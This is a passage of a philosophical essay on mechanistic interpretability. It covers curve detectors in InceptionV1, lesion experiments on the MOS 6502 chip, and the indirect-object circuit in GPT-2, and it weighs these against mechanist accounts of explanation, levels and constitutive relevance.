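*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows how the last step works. In the grid of weights from an early curve detector to a full one at the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the full detector adds up evidence for a small piece of curve at each point of the arc. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same arc, which would explain why the weak responses to opposite curves disappear. Full detectors at other angles have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match, so anyone who understands one of the ten neurons understands roughly how the others work.

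This account leaves out many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand. It also simplifies the connection between the fourth and fifth layers, which has two stages with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero. The researchers ignored that step and multiplied the two sets of weights together, so the grids they read are approximations.

The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. But the study does not trace their effect all the way to a label such as "beagle". It explains the responses of ten neurons, which is a much narrower phenomenon than the classification of photographs.

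### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Olah then built a small network of artificial curve detectors by choosing all the weights himself. Olah and colleagues call this a "cleanroom reimplementation", a term from software engineering for reproducing what a program does without copying its code. Copying InceptionV1's weights would have reproduced its behavior whether or not anyone understood how it worked.

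The researchers showed the same drawn curves to InceptionV1 and the hand-built network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* describes the hand-set weights as "significantly" mimicking the original detectors. However, the hand-built network could not handle varied colours and textures as InceptionV1 does.

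### Decomposition, localisation and recomposition

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies biologists use to discover mechanisms. Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or its behaviour into simpler operations. Localisation means assigning each operation to the part that performs it. A physiologist might divide digestion into breaking food down and absorbing it, and then locate most of the absorption in the small intestine. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) stresses that localisation commits researchers to showing that something in the system performs each operation.

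Bechtel and Abrahamsen added recomposition, in which scientists combine what they have learned about the parts, for instance in a computer model. Scientists can know what each part does on its own without knowing whether the parts together would produce the phenomenon.

Decomposition, localisation and recomposition all have counterparts in the curve study. The researchers decomposed the network into families of neurons, and curve detection into three operations: finding edges, joining them into lines and small curves, and joining those into larger curves. They localised these operations by using visualisations and weights to work out which neurons perform each one. The hand-built network was the recomposition. The researchers could see every neuron from the start and had to discover the operations, whereas biologists often have to infer that a part exists from what it seems to do.

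Kästner and Crook argue that this is the kind of mechanistic explanation life scientists use. In their view, most research on explainable AI develops separate methods for different situations. One method might show which words led a program to reject an email, and another might show what an applicant would have to change to get a loan. These methods can be useful, but they don't show how a system's parts work together, which people need to know to predict its behaviour in new situations.

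One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests when it will happen again.

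Kästner and Crook argue that the coordinated use of methods makes research mechanistic, since a biologist or a researcher studying curve detectors can use a single technique, such as visualisation, without explaining anything. Critics might object that neuroscientists have worked this way for decades and still can't explain the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that a network is easier to study because researchers know all its weights and can make any intervention precisely.

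If we set aside whether software can be a mechanism, the comparison with biology holds up well for the curve circuit. The account identifies the parts, describes what each kind of part does, and shows how they connect. It also fits the reverse-engineering reading, because it recovers a procedure that a person can follow and reuse. But Kästner and Crook go further and say that the researchers explained how the first five layers work. Most of the 1,056 neurons in those layers have been studied far less closely than the curve family, so the account of the layers as a whole is still a mechanism sketch.

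### Was the rebuilding a severe test?

Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilding as a severe test of the researchers' hypothesis, in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. An exam is not a severe test of understanding if the students have seen the answers beforehand, because those who understand nothing would probably pass too.

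The rebuilding is a severe test of the claim that this design is enough to detect curves, because a network built from a description that left out an essential step would probably have failed. But Kästner and Crook have a stronger claim in mind, that InceptionV1 itself works this way. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence for that claim, and on its own supports only a how-possibly account, because different procedures can give the same outputs, as with Marr's cash register. A programmer could write software that fits circles to the outlines in a drawing and make it respond most strongly at the same angles as the ten neurons. Its responses might match InceptionV1's as closely as the rebuilt network's do, although InceptionV1 does not fit circles.

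InceptionV1's own weights are better evidence that the account is how-actually. Together with the earlier activations, the weights fully determine what a neuron does, so a pattern in the large weights is part of the cause of its response. The weights show that the pattern is present in InceptionV1, but not that it would be enough without the many small weights that nobody has explained. The hand-built network is some evidence that it would be, since a similar pattern there can detect drawn curves without them. Kästner and Crook also say that the hand-built network has the same structure as the original, which makes it more relevant than a circle-fitting program would be.

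The evidence would be even stronger if the two sets of weights matched closely at every layer. Researchers could also set the small weights in InceptionV1 to zero and see whether the ten neurons still respond to curves. Olah and colleagues accept a similar standard, saying that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. InceptionV1 must handle colour and texture in some way that the hand-built network does not, so the rebuilding is better evidence of how the neurons respond to shape than of how they ignore everything else.

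### Doubts about the pictures and the parts

Later researchers have questioned feature visualisation, which the curve study uses throughout. Geirhos and colleagues (2024) built networks in which the method produces arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the neurons respond to photographs. They did this by adding a circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images the method creates and processes the two differently. They also found that unmodified networks process the two kinds of image differently.

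Freiesleben (2024) examined feature visualisation and network dissection, a method that matches neurons with concepts that people have labelled in images. Kästner and Crook report that he concluded neither method is enough to establish what a part of a network does. They partly share this concern, because researchers make many choices when they produce and interpret the pictures, and may see what they expect.

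These objections are less serious because the pictures are not the only evidence. The tests with drawings and the hand-labelled photographs do not depend on feature visualisation. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* compares a visualisation to a variable name in a program, which helps a reader keep track of a neuron without fully describing it. The objections are stronger for the earlier layers, because the account of the circuit depends on names such as "line detector" for many neurons that the researchers did not test as thoroughly as the ten curve detectors.

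Single neurons may also be the wrong parts for explaining how the network detects curves, or only some of the parts needed. *Curve Detectors* notes gaps between the angles that the ten neurons cover and suggests that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, help to fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found features that respond to curves at several of the missing angles but do not correspond to any single neuron.

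Gorton's autoencoder also split a double curve neuron into two features for single curves and a third that still responded to both. The mixed feature became weaker when Gorton trained autoencoders under stronger pressure to keep few features active, which suggests that it was partly a product of the method. Gorton presents these results as early examples, not a systematic survey. They suggest that the original list of parts was incomplete, but they don't show that the ten neurons are unreal.

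Even a complete list might not explain the network, since a map of very many tiny parts may not give anyone understanding, a concern raised by the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020). All of InceptionV1's weights were available before the curve study began, but having them was not enough to understand the network.

Kästner and Crook answer a similar worry about the size of modern models by saying that researchers look for patterns instead of examining every parameter. Some patterns involve many parameters and recur throughout a network, and researchers may be able to automate part of the search. For some purposes, a fairly abstract description is enough. The curve circuit supports this reply, since its 50,000 parameters carry out a procedure that takes only a few sentences to describe.

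It is less clear how far the reply extends. The description of the curve circuit is short largely because the same pattern recurs at different angles, and a model that processes text may not have such a symmetry. GPT-3, the language model Kästner and Crook use as their example of a large model, has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. *Curve Detectors* reports that the basics of a neuron family are usually easy to grasp, but that work on this one took months instead of the expected week.

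## A microprocessor studied like a brain

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I computer, and a close variant, the 6507, was the processor in the Atari games console. Engineers designed these chips, so people know what every part does and how the parts work together. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience by studying the 6502 as if it were a brain and comparing their findings with how the chip is known to work.

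Jonas and Kording studied a simulation of the chip. Another team had stripped the casing from several chips with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. The simulator tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds.

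### Removing transistors one at a time

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording applied this approach to a microprocessor's transistors. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip still ran each game far enough to draw its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
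|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Some of the 186 transistors in the second row stop only Donkey Kong when removed, but they belong to circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", since it might lead a neuroscientist to call these "Donkey Kong transistors". The pattern would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

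A hypothetical fault shows how a part can be necessary for one game without having anything to do with that game. A simple binary adder works through two numbers column by column from the right. In each column, a small circuit takes one digit from each number, a and b, and the carry c from the column before:

sum = 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

carry = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

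Suppose a broken transistor holds the carry from the rightmost column at 0. The chip still gets 2 + 4 right, because that column has nothing to carry. But 3 + 1 gives 2, and every other sum of two odd numbers is also wrong. If Donkey Kong adds two odd numbers while starting up and the other games don't, only Donkey Kong fails.

Removing the transistor shows that it is causally relevant to Donkey Kong. Its causal role is to help pass on a carry during addition. Anyone who knows this role can predict which sums will go wrong in any program, including games that nobody has tested, which is impossible from the result of the removal alone.

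Methods that relied on observation did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of them directly controls brightness. Jonas and Kording also used a statistical method that infers influence from the order of events. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

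*Neuroscience needs behavior* calls it sobering that interventions on the processor could not explain how it worked. But Jonas and Kording mostly blame the design of the experiments rather than intervention itself. They say they would have learned far more from removing transistors if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. If the chip had only been doing addition, the faulty carry would have produced a regular pattern of wrong sums.

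### From relevance to role in a network

Ablation is the same kind of experiment. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A "Donkey Kong transistor" is necessary in this sense. The whole chip is necessary and sufficient for all three games, but saying so does not explain how any of them works. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also note that ablation measures how important components are, not how they affect one another.

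Removing a part can even mislead researchers about how important it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* attributes the difference to the way sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits. In language models, ablating an attention head can instead make it seem less important than it was, because later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

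Two components may also push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, so removing both changes nothing even though each matters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that splits a network's weights into components. To guard against dismissing such pairs as unimportant, the method requires the output to stay the same under many partial removals of the supposedly unimportant components. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers sample some at random and search for others that change the output most.

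*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends finding a component's role by first stating what operation it performs, then working out what an intervention should change, when, and what it should leave unchanged. For the carry transistor, the prediction would be that an intervention breaks sums of two odd numbers but not sums of two even numbers.

Even a full list of roles leaves out how the parts depend on one another. Li and colleagues (2016) showed in mice how a series of interventions can reveal these dependencies. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This suggests that either side can hold the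 plan and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one side, they might have concluded that it was unimportant.

The program in the console's memory determines whether it plays Donkey Kong or Pitfall, and the chip's wiring is the same for both. A trained network, by contrast, holds its abilities in its weights, so it could well have components that serve a single task. The chip study isn't evidence against such components, but it does show that removing a part and testing a few tasks is not enough to identify them.

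### Where a network has its parts

A console running Donkey Kong is a mechanism with several nested levels. The processor runs the game by executing instructions. To execute an addition, it fetches the instruction from memory, decodes it and turns on its arithmetic unit, which adds the numbers in two registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which contain logic gates. Each gate computes a simple function of its inputs, such as whether both are 1, and consists of a few transistors. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, analyses computers in the same way, but he treats logic gates as the smallest computing parts. He does not count an explanation of how transistors make up a gate as a computational explanation.

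Most large networks run on graphics processors, which also contain registers, gates and transistors, but none of these is a neuron of the network. The software stores weights and activations as numbers in memory and computes a layer by multiplying large grids of numbers. A circuit may compute one neuron's activation and then another's a moment later, and a different circuit may compute the first neuron's activation in the next run. Researchers who removed a transistor would therefore learn about the processor's arithmetic, not about curve detectors. Rabiza mentions a rare exception, neuromorphic hardware, where each neuron can have its own physical counterpart.

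A network's parts therefore belong to the level of the running program, as stored values and the operations on them. The parts can change location, which mechanists allow.

Some of what appears in a network's code may not be part of the running system. Miłkowski makes this point about C++ in *Computational Mechanisms and Models of Computation*. Before a C++ program can run, a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. The compiler may leave out inefficient steps, and some variables in the original code may have no identifiable counterpart afterwards. Software for neural networks can likewise merge several steps, so that the machine never stores some intermediate values separately. But when a researcher ablates a value by overwriting it and the output changes, that value has a physical counterpart that affects the output, at least in that run.

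### Whether a network is a mechanism at all

The curve study's comparison with biology didn't address whether a network has working parts at all. A network is a mathematical function, and functions don't seem to have working parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mathematical truths among the things that are not mechanisms. A network's output follows from its weights and input just as 7 follows from 3 + 4, without one number causing another.

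Rabiza considers the related objection that a description of a network leaves out the hardware, although a mechanistic explanation should include every causally relevant part. The description can leave out the hardware because computation is medium-independent, meaning that any material with enough distinguishable states, organised in the right way, could carry it out. A machine made of gears could run the same network, but much more slowly.

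Miłkowski argues that such a formal description is not a complete causal model of a computer. Explaining why a laptop takes a certain time to compute a million digits of π also requires facts about the hardware, such as the processor's clock speed. He therefore asks for both a formal model of the computation and an "instantiation blueprint" that describes the physical machine. Interpretability papers usually give only the formal model.

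Rabiza first replies that the description of a network is a mechanism sketch, relying on an idea from Piccinini and Craver's *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011). A psychologist might divide remembering into storing and retrieving without saying which parts of the brain do either. Piccinini and Craver consider this kind of analysis an incomplete mechanistic explanation, which somebody can complete by filling in the missing structure. Rabiza adds that for many questions about AI the hardware makes no difference. The hardware matters when speed matters, for instance if a self-driving car's processor is too slow to recognise objects in the camera's images.

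This reply is reasonable, but "sketch" is not quite the right word. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a sketch from a schema, which is an abstract description whose details one can fill in for a particular case. Engineers know how a graphics processor multiplies numbers, so an account of a network that leaves this out is closer to a schema. The account may still be a sketch if, for example, it includes an attention head whose role nobody knows.

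Some philosophers reject the idea behind the reply. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* argues that if what makes something a task does not depend on mechanisms, then analysing a task into steps is a different kind of explanation from describing a mechanism. For example, one can break long division into steps without claiming anything about the parts of the person or machine doing it. This is a good objection to an explanation that stops at the steps. It is weaker against a study that locates each step in particular activations and tests it by intervention, because such a study also makes claims about parts.

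The second reply draws on Piccinini's account of computing mechanisms, which are systems whose function is to turn inputs into outputs according to a rule. Piccinini applies this account even to a Turing machine, an imaginary computer in which a device moves along a tape divided into squares, reading and writing symbols. The machine's parts have functions, and their organisation explains what it computes. Piccinini compares its relation to a real computer with the relation between a triangle in geometry and a triangular object. Rabiza argues that networks are also functional mechanisms, whose parts are the values they compute with.

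This reply is weaker. Piccinini's Turing machine has parts in space by definition, since its tape is a row of squares, but the formula for a neuron does not give the neuron a location. The comparison with geometry also doesn't resolve the main difficulty. An abstract machine may have organised parts without any of them causing anything, just as a triangle in a textbook cannot hold up a shelf the way a triangular brace can.

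The replies therefore don't establish that the mathematical function is itself a mechanism. Rabiza makes the weaker claim that there are reasons to treat networks "as if they were mechanisms". Researchers don't need the stronger conclusion. The function is a specification, but they ablate and patch a network running on a processor, which is a physical process with parts that affect one another. An account of the network's algorithm, in Marr's sense, can describe a real mechanism in abstract terms if the values it mentions correspond to states of the machine. Whether the account has to include the hardware depends on the phenomenon. The clock speed is needed to explain why a model took ten seconds to answer "Paris", but usually not to explain why it gave that answer.

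### No privileged level

Mechanists think higher levels can give real explanations too, not just convenient ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, levels exist only within a particular mechanism and are not layers running through all of nature. The best level depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why a faulty chip gives 2 for 3 + 1 should look at the adder, but a mistake in the rules of a game is in the program, and inspecting the transistors wouldn't make it clearer.

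Williams and colleagues apply this view to interpretability. They criticise the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, which they find in phrases such as "carving neural networks at their joints". A method may divide the same network more finely or more coarsely depending on its settings. Both divisions may be useful, since a researcher who wants to control a model's outputs may need different parts from one who wants to detect deception, but researchers tend to treat the variation as a failure to find the true features. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

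This pluralism has limits, because researchers can choose which question to ask about a part and still get the answer wrong. One physiologist may treat the kidney as a regulator of blood pressure and another as a regulator of the body's salt and water, and both can be right. Calling a part a "Donkey Kong transistor" is a mistake at any level, because the part doesn't have that role.

A system's structure also makes some ways of dividing it into parts better than others. The economist Herbert Simon argued that parts are groups of elements that interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside the group. He illustrated why such groups are common with a story about two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds small units and then joins them, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. The other builds each watch as a single piece and has to start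 the whole watch again. Simon expected evolution to favour the first kind of construction, and engineers favour it too. It is less clear that training does, because training usually adjusts all of a network's weights together.

The right level is therefore partly an empirical matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the choice of part as a hypothesis and checking the adjacent levels. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to one thing should check whether the other neurons also carry that information. In monkeys' prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read off facts about the task after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to those facts. Higher levels can also be more stable. Researchers have found cases where a model's algorithm stayed much the same during training while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases,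 a description of the algorithm would stay accurate after a description of particular heads had gone out of date.

### The charge of reductionism

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the field studies models at the wrong level. They say the word "mechanistic" suggests clockwork, which people can take apart and understand step by step, while modern AI models are complex systems with huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach, representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and change them, for example to make a model more honest.

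Williams and colleagues answer that mechanists do not regard lower levels as more important or more real, so the field can dismiss the charge of reductionism. The analogy with the weather supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the greenhouse effect as an example of a mechanism, with parts that include the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. Climate scientists explain warming by what these parts do, without following single molecules. Mechanists also largely agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott, who stress that the whole is more than the sum of its parts and that organisation matters more than components in isolation.

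Representation engineering is also compatible with mechanistic explanation. A pattern across many neurons can be a component of a mechanism, and changing it is an intervention. If adding an "honesty" pattern makes a model more honest, the pattern is causally relevant, but its role is still unknown, as with the transistors. A mechanist would ask what produces the pattern and what later components do with it.

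Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger case when they criticise particular results. In one study they cite, researchers found a clear theme in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the theme disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. This is the same problem as with the fourth game. In another study, researchers at DeepMind spent months on a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and their account became less accurate when they slightly changed the format of the task. These cases show that some explanations were too narrow, a criticism mechanists would also make.

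Their argument from size does not depend on reductionism. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. The 6502, like the curve circuit, shows that a system with a short description cannot always be replaced by a smaller one. A short account of the chip's instructions, registers and adders covers many copies of the same small circuits, but the chip still needs all the copies.

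However, much of a language model's size may go into storing facts and exceptions that follow no short rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a summary loses these edge cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs. A higher-level description of patterns across many neurons leaves out exceptions too.

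## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. This study covers the path from the prompt to the answer, whereas the curve study stopped well short of the classifier's final labels. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), this is the most studied circuit in a language model.

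### The task and the measure

In the example, John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, the recipient. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates of this kind and filled them with common first names, places and objects. Each prompt introduces two people, repeats one name as the giver, and ends just before the recipient's name.

To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so the gap between two logits expresses how much likelier one token is than the other:

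logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln(p(Mary) / p(John))

Over 100,000 prompts, the average logit difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name was the likelier of the two in 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit found with it need not explain why GPT-2 predicts a name at all.

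A simple procedure is enough to make this choice:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues claim that the 26 heads carry out this procedure.

### Working back from the answer

Ordinary patching has a drawback when the aim is to trace a chain of heads. Replacing a head's activation changes the input to everything after it, so a researcher can't tell whether the head acts on the answer itself or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which tests one direct route from a sending head to a receiver:

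1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sending head its activation from the three-name prompt and hold every other head at its original activation. Record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more with that recorded input at the receiver. Let everything after the receiver run normally, and measure the logit difference.

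The three-name prompt has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it has no right answer. If the logit difference falls, the route carried information that the model needs to choose between Mary and John.

Wang and colleagues began with the output as the receiver and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on it. Patching three of them greatly lowered the logit difference. At the final word "to", these heads give the right name 59% of their attention on average, and Wang and colleagues suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers. This experiment establishes a causal role, which removing transistors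 from the microprocessor did not.

Patching two other heads raised the logit difference instead. These heads also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. Using path patching, they found four earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four earlier heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject.

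The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching the heads' outputs from altered prompts into the original run.

| Information about the repeated name | Earlier position correct | Earlier position swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
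| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are logit differences, so a negative number means the model now gives "John" the higher logit. Position matters more than identity, since the model gets the answer wrong when the name is correct but the position is wrong, and is only less certain when the name is random but the position is correct. The S-inhibition heads therefore work mostly by signaling a position in the sentence, which the name movers avoid attending to.

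The position information comes from heads that operate at the second "John". Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the word after it, "went", because an earlier head has recorded there that the previous word was "John". Induction heads usually help predict that a sequence will repeat. Here their output gives later heads the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not find out how the output comes to contain that position.

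| Class of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Records at "went" that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first one and marks its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attends to "went" and marks the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", reads this information and turns the name movers away from "John" |
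| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Does little normally, but takes over if the name movers are missing |

Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain word positions, and the circuit covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. One duplicate token head and two induction heads spread their attention widely, so their roles are less certain.

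The account fits both the causal-mechanistic and the reverse-engineering reading of "mechanistic", because it recovers a procedure and assigns each step to particular heads. But it has gaps. Wang and colleagues left out the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons that each transformer layer contains along with its attention heads. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. They also don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The account is therefore a mechanism sketch, although its middle steps are unusually detailed.

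### Testing one head for relevance

In 2007 Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon. The mutual manipulability test, as Craver, Glennan and Povich restate it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), has three clauses:

1. The component is part of the system.
2. Under the relevant conditions, some change to what the component does changes what the system does.
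3. Under the relevant conditions, some change to what the system does changes what the component does.

Head 9.9, a name mover in the tenth layer, appears to pass. It meets the first clause because it is part of GPT-2. For the second, patching the head's direct route to the output with activations from a three-name prompt lowers the logit difference, so changing the head changes the answer. We can test the third by changing the prompt. If the prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John", and the head should attend to "John". Wang and colleagues' results imply that it generally does, since the name movers attended to the right name across prompts with different names in different orders.

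Philosophers have had trouble with the third clause. Craver based the test on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. Suppose a doctor injects a drug to learn whether it lowers blood pressure. If the injection itself frightens the patient, the result is hard to interpret, because the fright may change blood pressure independently of the drug.

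Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when someone touches it. The movement consists in certain cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing. Touching the plant does not make the cells release ions by moving the leaf. A whole cannot behave differently unless at least one of its parts does, so whatever changes the whole also changes some part by a separate route, which Woodward's conditions forbid. On a strict reading, either no part could pass Craver's test or constitution would be a kind of causation, which most mechanists deny.

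The objection also applies to head 9.9. Changing the prompt changes the head's activity, which then helps to change GPT-2's answer, not the other way around.

In their reply, Craver and colleagues accept that interventions on a whole cannot work in the way the critics describe, but they deny that scientists ever made them. They propose treating a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output. When someone touches a certain roundworm on the head, a sensory neuron fires and the worm backs away. An experimenter who touches the worm and records from the neuron intervenes on the input and measures a step between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues conclude that being a component means lying causally between the input and the output, an idea that Harinen (2014) had developed in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. This view is also consistent with Craver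 and Bechtel's earlier argument that causes and effects must be at the same level of a mechanism.

Their revised test combines three experiments with a condition on how they fit together:

- Blocking the component while the input is present changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the component produces the output.
- Supplying the input activates the component as the output occurs.
- The component's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three.

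The matching condition rules out misleading results from extreme interventions. Overstimulating the worm's sensory neuron can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair never does, so the neuron's death is not evidence about how the worm responds to touch. Interpretability researchers face a similar risk when they set a component's activation to zero, because it may never be zero in normal use. Patching is safer in this respect, since the replacement value comes from another real prompt.

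As a group, the four S-inhibition heads do well on the revised test. Patching in activations from three-name prompts corresponds to blocking the heads, and it lowers the logit difference. Patching in activations from a sentence in which Mary is the giver corresponds to stimulating them, and it makes the model prefer "John". On ordinary prompts the heads attend to the repeated name, and all the patched values come from sentences of the same kind. However, the stimulation experiment changed all four heads at once, so it is evidence about the group and not about each head.

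### Whether constitution is a kind of causation

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that the reply saves the test by giving up its purpose. Craver had wanted constitution to be a distinct relation between a whole and its parts. In the revised account, the input causes the component's activity, which causes the output, and this is ordinary causation. Touching the worm also doesn't change the relation between touch and retreat, which would take something like rewiring its brain. By the same reasoning, a new prompt changes one run of GPT-2, but changing how the model generally turns prompts into answers would require different weights.

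They also show that a component could pass every part of the revised test without connecting the input to the output. In their hypothetical system, the input affects the component only under one background condition, and the component affects the output only under others. Each experiment succeeds when run under the right condition, but there is no condition under which the input affects the output through the component. Path patching gives some protection against this mistake because it inserts a value that the head actually produces when the prompt is changed, and the researcher observes how that value affects the answer to the original prompt.

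Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that uses the original objection to define a phenomenon's components. The components are, roughly, the smallest set of the phenomenon's parts such that nothing can change the phenomenon without also changing something in the set. If researchers repeatedly fail to find a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any of these parts, the best explanation is that the phenomenon consists in what the parts do.

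Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the 2021 account reduces constitution to causation but does not regard this as a defeat for mechanists. Şerban argues that mechanists' explanations are powerful because scientists have good methods for studying complicated causal structures, and that a special relation of constitution adds nothing. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, takes a position in between. Experiments directly reveal only causes and effects, but the variables can belong to different levels, such as a worm's movement and the firing of its neurons. Kistler argues that scientists need constitution to combine these results into one model, and that without it there would be no levels, just chains of events at some fundamental level that may not exist.

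Much of the evidence for the GPT-2 circuit does not depend on which of these views is right. Path patching, for example, is suitable evidence that the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers, because that claim is about one set of heads affecting another. The dispute matters more for the claim that discarding the repeated name *consists in* what the S-inhibition heads do, because this claim relates a step in an algorithm to parts of a network. If Kistler is right, causal experiments support it only when combined with further assumptions about how the two levels are related.

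Causal betweenness also rules out too few components in a transformer. Each layer adds to a running total that later layers read, so nearly every head lies on some route from the prompt to the answer. Researchers narrow the set of heads by choosing which prompts to compare. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their activations with averages over three-name prompts, computed separately for each template. This removes information that differs between prompts with the same template, such as which name a head is copying, but keeps information those prompts share, such as the fact that the head is copying a name.

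Components whose contribution is constant are therefore left out of the circuit, even if the model needs them. Craver and colleagues discuss a similar case, the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle between the pedals. Pedalling does not change the bracket, so their test cannot detect it, but they still count it as part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity and road friction would then qualify equally well. Researchers who report a circuit should say which conditions their comparison holds constant, so that readers don't assume a missing component is unnecessary.

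### All and only the relevant heads

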